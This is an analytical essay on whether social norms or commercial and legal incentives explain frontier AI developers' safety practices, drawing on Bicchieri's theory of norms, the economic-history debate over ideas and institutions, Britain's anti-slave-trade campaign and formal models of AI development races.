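# Do norms or incentives explain the safety practices of frontier AI developers?

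## The question and what counts as a norm or an incentive

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and xAI also belong to the group. Some of the abilities that make their models useful, such as writing software or advising on laboratory work, could also help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon. To reduce that danger, the developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, using their own staff and outsiders, and publish reports on the results. They limit who may use a model and what it will help with, monitor use for signs of abuse, and guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. They occasionally delay a release.

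Many of these steps are now part of a safety framework, a developer's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards. Eight state conditions under which they would halt development of a model. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, the first in September 2023.

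Why would companies in fierce commercial competition take safety precautions? One answer is that AI professionals came to think the precautions were right, and their employers' conduct followed. The other is that developers take precautions only while they are profitable, given their rivals, their customers and the law. Economic historians have a similar but much older debate about whether ideas or institutions (the rules under which people deal with one another) made the modern world rich.

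### Commitments and practices

A safety practice is something a developer does to reduce harm from its models, whether or not it promised to. A safety commitment is a public promise about future practice. Either can change without the other. One company may delete a promise to run a test but keep running it, while another leaves the promise on its website for years as its testing team shrinks to nothing. Someone who inferred practices from published commitments would wrongly see a decline at the first company and none at the second.

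AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what the developers do, distinguishes between taking a good action, announcing it, demonstrating it, explaining how the company plans to act in some future situation, and making a binding commitment. It asks companies to keep explanations of plans separate from binding commitments. For measures that cost a lot and achieve little when one company acts alone, it recommends that a company commit to the measure on assurance that every other frontier developer will take it too. Without that assurance, a company could go years without taking the measure and still not break its promise.

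In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well sixteen companies had kept their eight promises to the White House. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in the companies' own disclosures up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

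A score of zero means that the search found no sufficient document, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to disclose its measures. High scores don't show that the commitments changed what companies did, since OpenAI might have done the same things without promising anything. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to come with reports that show what companies changed because of them. METR's counts of framework elements also need caution because they record what companies wrote, and xAI's framework, for example, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

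### What a norm is

In everyday speech a norm can be a habit, a moral rule or a law. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a much tighter definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. Take a rule *R*, a population *P*, and a type of situation *S* in which people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* meets two conditions:

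- Each person knows that *R* exists and applies to situations of type *S*.
- Each person prefers to follow *R* in those situations, provided that (a) she believes enough of *P* follows it, and (b) she believes enough of *P* expects her to follow it. In a variant of (b), she also believes that these people want her to conform and may reward or punish her.

Bicchieri calls the belief in (a) an empirical expectation and the belief in (b) a normative expectation. For AI, *R* might be "test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it", and *P* the people who decide on releases at frontier developers. *P* has to be made up of people because a company has no beliefs of its own. A claim about a company's norms is therefore a claim about its executives and staff, or about the profession they belong to.

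A norm can exist without anyone following it. It exists when enough people prefer to follow it under certain conditions, but they follow it only when enough of them also think those conditions hold. For example, every safety lead in the industry might be willing to wait for test results if the others waited, but still not wait because each believes the others don't.

*The Rules We Live By* uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how following a norm differs from self-interest. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Here are the chapter's preference rankings for two of its player types, with "restrain" standing for cooperate and "race" for defect.

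| What moves the decision-maker | Both restrain | Only the rival races | Only this developer races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow self-interest | 2nd | 4th | 1st | 3rd |
| A norm of restraint | 1st | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |

A self-interested player races whatever the rival does, while a norm follower restrains if she expects restraint and races if she expects racing. Two norm followers can therefore settle stably into either outcome. Once everyone expects a race, both kinds of player race, which makes it hard to explain the industry from its behavior. A developer that drops a safeguard because its rivals dropped theirs, for example, fits both explanations. The explanations predict different behavior only where decision-makers expected restraint from rivals and could have gained by cheating.

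Some people would show restraint whatever others did. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri 2014) reserves the term "moral norm" for rules that people follow unconditionally in this way. That others do the same is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues, but not for committing an atrocity. A scientist who would refuse to release an untested model even if every rival released one has a moral conviction. Convictions belong with norms on the "ideas" side of the dispute, but restraint based on conviction, unlike restraint based on a norm, should continue after a rival defects.

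### What an incentive is

An incentive is an external gain or loss that makes an act more or less attractive, regardless of what the actor thinks is right. Examples include fines, lost sales and higher insurance premiums.

Incentives are hard to separate from norms because people also punish those who break norms. Some theorists have concluded that there is no boundary. *Social Norms* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes cost-benefit models in which a norm is just a pattern of behavior plus the penalties for deviating from it, and people comply when that leaves them better off than deviating would. The entry gives several reasons to doubt this. Some norms carry no sanctions, and people often follow a norm even when they are anonymous and almost certain not to get caught. Punishing others also burdens the punisher, so these models need to explain why anyone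 does it. And if only penalties mattered, it would make no difference to a person whether others complied, but it makes a great deal of difference.

That suggests two thought experiments. The first removes the penalty and leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. If the practice stops, an incentive sustained it. The second restores the penalty and removes the belief that others comply. If the practice stops then, it depended on a norm. Some people would stop in both experiments, because the variant of condition (b) includes those who conform only because someone might punish them, as long as their willingness also depends on what others do.

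### Three hard cases

Reputation is the most familiar of the cases that are hard to classify as a norm or an incentive. Suppose that researchers, journalists and large customers all think a responsible developer tests its models before release, and that each thinks so partly because the others do. Testing is then a norm among them. A chief executive who privately considers the tests a waste of time still has an incentive to run them, because these people's good opinion brings her contracts and recruits and their disapproval would lose her both. That incentive consists entirely of other people's norm. Bicchieri finds the same arrangement in ordinary employment, where contracts set the formal terms but reputation, gossip and blacklisting usually have more influence.

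A developer's reputation depends only on what outsiders can see. People may endorse a norm in public and ignore it in private if they can hide the breach, so a developer that cares only about its reputation should skimp on safety where outsiders can't check. The very low scores for the security of model weights fit this prediction, since outsiders can hardly inspect a company's defenses. But the scores are weak evidence for it, because the same secrecy would also hide good security from the scorers.

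The threat that staff will leave also combines a norm with an incentive. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, examined six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers and attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and high bargaining power, which came from strong demand for a limited supply of talent. The culture is a norm among the staff, and their scarcity makes it an incentive for the employer. If talent were plentiful, the company would replace staff who resigned over their views. Scarce staff who lacked a shared culture would presumably bargain for pay instead.

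Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how norms and incentives can combine. It drew attention to AI safety (Perrigo 2026, *The AI Tipping Point*), and it differed from earlier departures in that key colleagues who were staying publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Their public agreement gives managers an incentive to respond, because it makes them wonder who else might leave. The managers may also agree with the protest, in which case it influences them through a norm as well. Knowing whether companies concede more to staff who are harder to replace would help separate the two effects.

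The last case is safety work that a company does to head off a law. The best evidence comes from pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that restrain themselves just enough that consumers no longer find it worth organizing for legislation. It also finds that firms cut releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, rose. So a belief spreading among the public changed firms' conduct through the prospect of a law, and the managers need not have shared that belief.

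*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In a summary for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra says firms may be signaling that they have the problem under control and that onerous regulation is unnecessary. A company with this motive has reason to do only enough to satisfy these groups, which may be much less than the danger calls for. It also has reason to want its rivals to join, so an industry-wide pledge does not prove that the industry shares a norm.

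Incentives can also create norms. *Social Norms* describes Bicchieri's view that people who have learned to cooperate in a small group, where others can watch and retaliate, cooperate by default in new situations and stop only when the disadvantages clearly outweigh the benefits. A developer might therefore start testing models to please a regulator and still be testing them years after the regulator has lost interest.

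### The rival hypotheses

The incentive hypothesis can hold even if everyone at a developer sincerely worries about catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports an objection from inside the industry that a company may lose commercial leadership to a rival if it slows its capability research. Voluntary promises do little to counter this pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers define safety for themselves, judge whether they have met their own standards and revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards, the market rewards others for following.

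Competition may also change what people believe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes its title phrase from the study of industrial accidents, where it means the gradual acceptance of unsafe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong. Each time companies deploy a generation of models without catastrophe, stricter standards become harder to argue for in the next. If that is right, people do follow norms, but those norms drift towards whatever competition rewards, so an explanation based on norms alone is incomplete.

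Developers who respond to incentives may still invest in safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) acknowledges that safety can be profitable if customers want it or if companies fear costly regulation. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), competition among firms that build products on a language model generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximize the industry's profit. The language model's provider, however, may spend too little because others capture part of the benefit. The incentive hypothesis therefore predicts that companies will do safety work where it is profitable, that their practices will change soon after laws, prices or rivals' conduct change, and that companies under the same pressures will come to behave alike whatever their founders believe.

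The content of the practices gives some support to the case for norms. A company that only wanted to look safe had many ways to do so, and nothing in the market required it to write down capability thresholds. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and within about two years twelve companies had one. Most of the frameworks covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half covered the automation of AI research. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers thresholds, which nine companies' policies already contained. The sequence suggests that professionals worked out what safe conduct looks like and legislators then made it a legal duty. It doesn't prove this, because the companies may have published early in the expectation of legislation.

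If norms explain safety practices, companies in the same market should behave differently when their professional cultures differ. Their conduct should change when professional opinion changes, even if laws and prices don't. Companies should also keep their practices when costs rise somewhat, but drop them quickly once people conclude that others have stopped.

A mixed position is that norms and incentives govern different practices. Norms might settle questions that need expert judgment and cost a company little to act on, such as which dangers to test for and what to put in a report. Incentives might settle whether a company holds back a valuable model for three months. This position is plausible, but it will fit any evidence unless its defenders say in advance which practices they expect norms to explain and which they expect incentives to explain.

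The answer matters to anyone deciding how to make AI safer. If professional norms drive practice, it makes sense to argue with researchers, write better standards and support staff who object. If incentives do, the same effort should go into legislation, liability and large customers' contracts. Some professionals have already appealed to the US government, which could change the incentives for all their employers at once. In July 2026, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), senior staff published an open letter urging the government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up.

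The two strategies can support each other, since persuading voters or hard-to-replace engineers is one way to change a company's incentives. They can also conflict. If Malhotra and colleagues' results on pollution also apply to AI, a campaign that persuades every developer to adopt modest voluntary safeguards may weaken demand for a stricter law.

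## How economic historians argued over ideas and institutions

The average income in a country such as Britain or Japan has risen from about $3 a day in today's money, before modern growth began, to roughly $100 now. In *Max U vs. Humanomics* (McCloskey 2015), the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey estimates that incomes have risen 20- to 30-fold since 1800, or more than 100-fold after allowing for improvements in lamps, medicines and other goods that price indices measure badly. Economic historians broadly accept these figures but disagree about what caused the rise. Their debate has produced some useful ways to distinguish changes in what people think from changes in the rules they live under.

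Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave an institutional answer in a 1989 paper. They argued that a king strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to seize it, so his promise not to is hard to believe when he needs money for a war. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament could make the Crown keep its promises, and lenders and investors had less to fear. Greif and Mokyr (2016), in *Institutions and economic history*, credit the paper with two ideas that later researchers used heavily: the commitment problem (here, a ruler's inability to make a believable promise) and constraints on the executive. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson took a similar approach to the present day in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), comparing North Korea with South Korea and the Arizona half of the city of Nogales with the Mexican half.

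McCloskey thinks ethics and talk changed instead. By ethics she means what a society honors or dishonors. In her account, the Dutch and then the British stopped despising merchants and inventors and began to admire them. Once trade and invention were honorable, far more people tried out new ideas.

Joel Mokyr stands between the two camps. In an essay for Liberty Matters' online debate *False Dichotomy*, he traces growth to a culture of useful knowledge that developed in Europe between 1500 and 1700. Scholars in many countries wrote to each other, criticized each other's work and made their discoveries public as quickly as possible. They called their network the Republic of Letters. It had no government, but its members rewarded good work with reputation, which could lead to patronage and a comfortable job. Mokyr calls the network an institution, although it depended on shared beliefs about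 how scholars ought to behave.

### Magnitude and timing

McCloskey's first argument is about magnitude. If bad government and market failures hold a country at 20% of its potential income, a perfect government would raise income from 20 to 100, a fivefold increase. (McCloskey divides the gain of 80 by the original 20 and gets four.) That is a huge improvement, but far less than thirtyfold.

Actual reforms did much less. McCloskey (2021), in *Institutions Matter, But Not as Much as Neo-institutionalists Believe*, says that the enclosure of common land in the eighteenth century raised national income by only 2%, and that it would take 1,500 such gains to produce modern incomes. She gets that figure by adding the gains together. If they compounded, about 175 would still be needed.

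Better rules move labor and capital to better uses, but each such move raises output only once. McCloskey attributes most of the growth to new things, such as electric motors and research universities. Her argument is strong against the view that secure property made Britain rich by improving the use of existing resources, but weaker against the view that it encouraged people to invent. She grants that better institutions could have encouraged invention, but complains that institutional economists have no theory of how. Even if she is right, the effect could still have been large.

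McCloskey also argues that the timing is wrong. If the settlement after 1688 caused the growth, property should have been insecure beforehand and growth should have followed fairly soon. She says that England had well-established property and contract law before Edward I came to the throne in 1272, and that rapid growth came a century or more after the Glorious Revolution. In her view, corporate law changed after attitudes did, and a time traveler from 1630 would have found the courts and property law of 1830 familiar, but not the admiration for commerce.

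### Greif and Mokyr's reply

Greif and Mokyr concede that it is hard to explain the telegraph or anesthesia with property rights. Their main objection is that McCloskey defines institutions as formal rules, and so looks for institutional change in the wrong place. The same formal rules can support quite different institutions if people's expectations and beliefs about them change.

One of their examples is patents. Parliament made no meaningful change to the patent statute between 1624 and 1852. In the early years, though, the Crown granted monopolies through patents to raise money and reward favorites. People resented this so much that Parliament closed the Patent Office during the Civil War. The Crown reopened it after 1660 but no longer used it to raise money this way.

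Poor relief changed even more, although the 1601 act that governed it stayed in force, with some amendments, until 1834. Between the late seventeenth and late eighteenth centuries, spending on relief rose from less than 1% of national income to about 2%. By the early nineteenth century, 40–45% of recipients needed help only occasionally, for example because they were sick or out of work. Greif and Mokyr argue that this relief kept the peace while machines were destroying jobs, and that the local officials who ran it had come to understand this purpose.

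These examples weaken McCloskey's argument from timing, because her time traveler could have read the statutes of 1630 and 1830 and missed the changes that mattered. But they are also hard to explain with a purely institutional account. The change in both cases was largely in people's ideas about the proper use of a law, so McCloskey could claim both as evidence for her view.

Greif and Mokyr's own view is that ideas and institutions need each other. They write it as

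*G* = min(*N*, *D*),

where *G* is growth, *N* is the quality of institutions and *D* is the quality of ideas. If *N* is 3 and *D* is 8, growth is 3. Raising *D* to 10 achieves nothing, while raising *N* to 5 lifts growth to 5. They also offer a milder version in which growth depends on *N*ᵃ*D*ᵇ, so that more of either factor makes the other more productive.

If something like this is true of AI developers, it makes sense to ask which factor currently limits their safety work, but little sense to ask what percentage of that work comes from norms. For example, a company full of worried researchers might do no more testing if they became more worried, but might do much more if a law stopped its rivals from skipping the tests.

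McCloskey herself says that prosperity requires reasonably good institutions, as life requires oxygen, but that they are not sufficient. She also allows that institutions and ideas can interact. So the remaining disagreement is mostly about which of the two changed in eighteenth-century Britain.

The Korean border divided people with a common culture and history, and Mokyr's essay in Liberty Matters puts North Korea's income per head at one-eighteenth of South Korea's. It is hard to believe that a difference in ethics explains such a gap. The comparison shows that bad institutions can keep a country poor after others have learned how to get rich, but it cannot settle why growth took off after 1750. Greif and Mokyr warn that a factor that explains differences between countries may not explain that takeoff.

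In *Max U vs. Humanomics*, McCloskey gives a comparison that points the other way. New Zealand tied for first place in a 2012 ranking of honest government and Italy came seventy-second, yet their average incomes in 2010 were almost the same, at $88.20 and $86.80 a day. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than Korea about the effect of institutions, but it does show that a country can be rich despite bad public institutions.

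### Why "ideas or institutions" is not "norms or incentives"

The distinction between ideas and institutions doesn't match the one between norms and incentives. North counted informal constraints, including norms, as institutions. Greif, in a passage that Greif and Mokyr quote, goes further and defines incentives to include expectations, beliefs and internalized norms. By that definition, a researcher whose conscience stops her from releasing an untested model is responding to an incentive, though she wouldn't be if incentives were only external gains and losses.

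"Ideas" is also a broader category than "norms". McCloskey's examples of ideas include James Watt's separate condenser for the steam engine, which is not a norm. Similarly, if someone invents a cheap and reliable test for a dangerous AI ability, companies may start using it even though nobody's views about right and wrong have changed. An observer who saw only the new practice might wrongly attribute it to a change in norms.

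McCloskey objects strongly to the broad definition of institutions. She says that once the definition includes ethics, the theory becomes a tautology: "Ideas that cause growth cause growth."

*Max U vs. Humanomics* points out that the written rules are probably the same on bribery in Sweden and India, and on jaywalking in Germany and Evanston, Illinois. It argues that people behave differently because their ethics differ. A theory that counts both rules and ethics as "institutions" cannot be used to tell which of them made the difference.

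McCloskey disagreed with Acemoglu and Robinson about why hospital nurses in India kept missing work after economists introduced time clocks to reduce absenteeism. The nurses had conspired with their bosses to get around the clocks. Acemoglu and Robinson blamed the institutional structure, while McCloskey blamed a lack of professional ethics among the nurses and their bosses. Both explanations fit what happened. An outside inspector whom the hospitals couldn't influence might have helped to show which was right, since a recovery in attendance would have suggested that the cause was weak enforcement.

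The charge of tautology is fair when someone uses the broad definition to settle the argument in favor of institutions, but less fair when applied to Greif and Mokyr's specific claims, which could turn out to be false. For example, historians could find that places with generous poor relief had just as many riots over machinery as places without it.

### McCloskey's equation

*Max U vs. Humanomics* sets out a way of keeping the different influences on behavior apart:

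*B* = *α* + *βP* + *γS* + *δL* + *ε*

- *B* is the behavior to explain, such as the number of weeks a developer spends testing a model.
- *P* stands for price, profit and prudence.
- *S* stands for speech, stories, shame and the sacred.
- *L* stands for law, including the state's power to enforce it.
- *α* is the level of *B* when the other variables are zero, and *ε* covers everything the equation leaves out.

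Each coefficient (*β*, *γ* and *δ*) measures how much *B* changes when its variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. For AI developers, *P* and *L* are mostly incentives and *S* is mostly norms, although reputation belongs under both *P* and *S*.

McCloskey thinks the variables interact. When the Hudson's Bay Company paid Indigenous hunters in Canada more for beaver pelts, the hunters depleted the beaver population, as a simple theory of prices would predict. But local customs, including a right to hunt for food, had discouraged strong property rights in the animals. With different customs, the same price might have done less damage. The equation would need another term combining *P* and *S* to capture this.

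Her statistical point is that a study that leaves out *S* will usually get *P* wrong as well, if the two are related. Suppose that *β* is 1 and *γ* is 2, and ignore law. Suppose also that *S* tends to be 0.5 higher for each extra unit of *P*, perhaps because companies with safety-conscious customers also attract safety-conscious staff. Then a company with one more unit of *P* does 1 more week of testing because of *P* itself, and another 2 × 0.5 = 1 week because of *S*. Someone who compares companies on *P* alone sees 2 extra weeks and attributes both to profit:

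apparent *β* = *β* + *γ* × 0.5 = 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

This is omitted-variable bias, which can also hide an effect. If *S* were 0.5 lower for each extra unit of *P*, the apparent *β* would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that profit had no effect.

People who study only norms can make the same mistake. If *S* always equals half of *P*, each extra unit of *S* comes with two extra units of *P*, and the apparent *γ* is 2 + 2 = 4. Each camp would overestimate the effect of its preferred cause by a factor of two. Adding the missing variable wouldn't help in this extreme case, because it is impossible to estimate the separate effects of two variables that always change in exact proportion.

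The reason *P* and *S* move together also affects whether an apparent *β* of 2 is misleading. If higher profits from safety gradually persuade staff that safety matters, a policy that raises *P* by one unit will eventually produce 2 extra weeks of testing. If safety-minded staff chose the company for other reasons, the same policy will produce only 1 extra week.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

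The clearest evidence that *S* matters would be a case where people did something that *P* and *L* both discouraged. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the most famous candidate. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807, and for the next sixty years Britain tried to stop other countries' slave trades.

Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, set a demanding standard for a costly moral act. The state must justify the act on moral grounds, and the act must, on balance, harm the material interests of the state's own citizens. Many or most citizens should realize that it has costs, and its strongest supporters should bear some of them, which rules out a small group that imposes all the costs on others.

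They estimate that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, and about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. Untied development aid from rich countries, by comparison, averaged 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996. The naval, diplomatic and legal effort accounted for only 0.05%, and compensation to slave owners for 0.09%. Nearly all the rest was lost trade and more expensive sugar. (The items they list add up to 1.95%, a little more than their stated total of 1.78%.)

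Most of the cost was lost business, so the estimate depends on how much business there was to lose. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic self-interest ended slavery. According to Digital History's *Was slavery the engine of economic growth?*, he thought abolition came only after people began to see slavery as an obstacle to industrial progress. If he was right, Britain gave up something it no longer needed, and the sacrifice was much smaller than it looks.

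The timing counts against Williams. In *Econocide*, Drescher (1977) argued that Britain abolished the slave trade when its slave system was at the height of its potential. As The New York Review of Books explains, he used trade statistics, the kind of evidence Williams himself had relied on, to show that commerce with the British West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. Its share of British trade began a long decline only well after abolition. Kaufmann and Pape add that British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805 and only 15% by 1850, while competitors went on importing slaves.

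Rejecting Williams's economic explanation still leaves political ones. Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism* describes reformers within the British ruling class who saw abolition as a fitting aim for the empire after its defeat in America. By 1807 they also expected the United States to end slave imports soon, and did not want the Americans to take the moral credit. These motives help explain the 1807 vote, but they do much less to explain why Britain was still paying for the campaign decades later.

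Moral disapproval alone can't explain the campaign either. Kaufmann and Pape report that by the mid-eighteenth century most Britons had long thought slavery wrong, but that there was no significant movement against it before the 1780s. A historian of abolition interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* describes the same gap between holding an ideal and feeling compelled to act on it. We could therefore infer little about what AI companies will do from a survey showing that their researchers worry about catastrophe.

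According to Kaufmann and Pape, a committed minority of voters turned disapproval of slavery into policy. The movement's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and feared that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. After the electoral reform of 1832, they made up about 21% of voters, while the gap between the two main parties was between 4% and 16% of the vote. Even a party leader who cared nothing about slavery therefore had good reason not to offend them. The Dissenters' conviction gave politicians an incentive to act, much as the shared culture of scarce engineers can give their employer one.

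The Dissenters' conviction also seems to have been unconditional. British abolitionists expected other countries to follow their example, and were soon disappointed. People following a norm in Bicchieri's sense should have become less willing to go on when they saw others weren't complying. Instead, Britain increased its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty after 1844. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that acting alone may have helped, because countries that act together tend to ask whether they are contributing more than their share. But Britain's commitment had limits, and in 1846 Parliament ended the duties that had protected sugar grown by free labor, after which demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose.

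More recent work looks at individual politicians. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarizes a study by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the anti-slavery patrols. At their peak, the patrols took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main factor behind support for keeping them. This is good evidence that beliefs mattered, but members of Parliament who voted for the patrols were mostly spending other people's money, so the votes don't show that they would have accepted a similar cost themselves.

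### Four tests for AI developers

Four tests from these arguments can help explain what AI developers do. The simplest is timing, which means checking whether a safety practice changed after professional opinion changed or after the law or the market did. McCloskey could rely on a gap of a century, but for AI the gaps are months, and several possible causes often fall within the same period. Companies can also act in anticipation of a law, so the effect appears before its cause.

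We can also test an explanation by whether the proposed cause is large enough to produce the effect. A possible fine of $1 million can't by itself explain why a company gave up $100 million in sales, just as a 2% gain from enclosure can't explain a thirtyfold rise in income. Formal models of competition can help show how large an effect to expect. The test is less decisive when causes multiply each other's effects. For example, a small fine might matter a lot if it also convinces every company that its rivals will comply.

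As with Korea, a study of AI companies could compare cases in which one factor is held fixed. Companies under the same laws and competing for the same customers may have different cultures, and one company may operate before and after a new law with mostly the same staff. But while the border determined which government Koreans lived under, AI researchers choose employers whose views they share, and they move between companies. Companies also copy each other, so twelve companies with safety frameworks aren't twelve independent experiments. With so few cases, many of them under the same laws, there is little hope of estimating McCloskey's coefficients.

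The last test is whether the actor loses by its restraint. Restraint is better evidence of a norm or conviction when the people who decide on it know it will bring a loss, share in that loss and expect no larger gain. As with Britain, the greatest loss may be lost business, such as subscriptions that customers bought from a rival during a delay. Outsiders can rarely measure this, and a company that wants to look principled has a reason to exaggerate it. A company may also recover the money later through a better reputation, so a loss over one year could be an investment. Britain bore its losses for sixty years, while the oldest safety framework dates only from 2023.

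## What models of competition and of norms predict

Formal models can show how much restraint to expect from developers who care only about winning and surviving. If real developers show more restraint than that, something else, perhaps a norm, must be holding them back.

### A race without norms

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

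A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all start at the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

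*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If the calculated safety level *s* is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. When *μ* and the enmity *e* are both 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and five teams choose *s* = 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces these risks to 0% and 60%.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If everyone's capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts its safety until the rival no longer finds it worth competing. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2:

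| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. This effect outweighs the added danger if capability also matters much more than precautions. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

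These teams have no norms, but they often take precautions because they would lose the prize in a disaster. Precautions alone are therefore poor evidence of a norm. Moral beliefs can even reduce safety. A developer convinced that its rivals would use powerful AI badly has a high *e*, and the model predicts that it will cut its own safety to beat them.

### How hard competition pushes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the pressure to race into parts. In its model, three companies choose how much computing power to use to make AI more capable, while AI increasingly automates its own development. Going slower gives them more time to learn about safety. The model calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) for a company to accept the delay.

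If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept a month's delay that reduced the danger by 0.0025. A racing company would accept it only for a reduction of about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 reflects ordinary impatience, 0.005 arises because the company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 comes from the better chance of commercial leadership that speed would give it. Racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under the common rule.

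These figures aren't forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model sets the strength of competition so that companies spend half their computing power on capability research. It therefore can't show that competition makes real developers race. It shows how strong competition would have to be to make self-interested companies race that hard. The result also depends on the danger. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule in the main scenario, but only 44% if the chance of catastrophe is 25%. (Both are averages over two ways of doing the calculation.)

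In the model, if one company sets an example by slowing to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve. If every company instead raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 54%, because they all speed up.

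Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects to lose, on average, from achieving AGI. So an executive who calls AI dangerous may be sincere even while building it.

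### Restraint without norms

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange. Both men would prefer restraint if others showed it too. A pure profit-maximizer can have the same preference, so their answers don't establish that either follows a norm, even though the answers resemble Bicchieri's definition of one.

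Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, explain when. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, up to a top speed of 1, while knowledge about safety advances at a speed *v* below 1. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Let *λ* be the effective hazard, a measure of how likely a disaster is per unit of time if both firms race. There are three cases:

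- If *λ* is below (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they can't sustain a lasting agreement to stay level with safety.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *v*)*α*, both racing and staying level with safety are stable.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *v*)*α*, staying level with safety is stable and all-out racing isn't.

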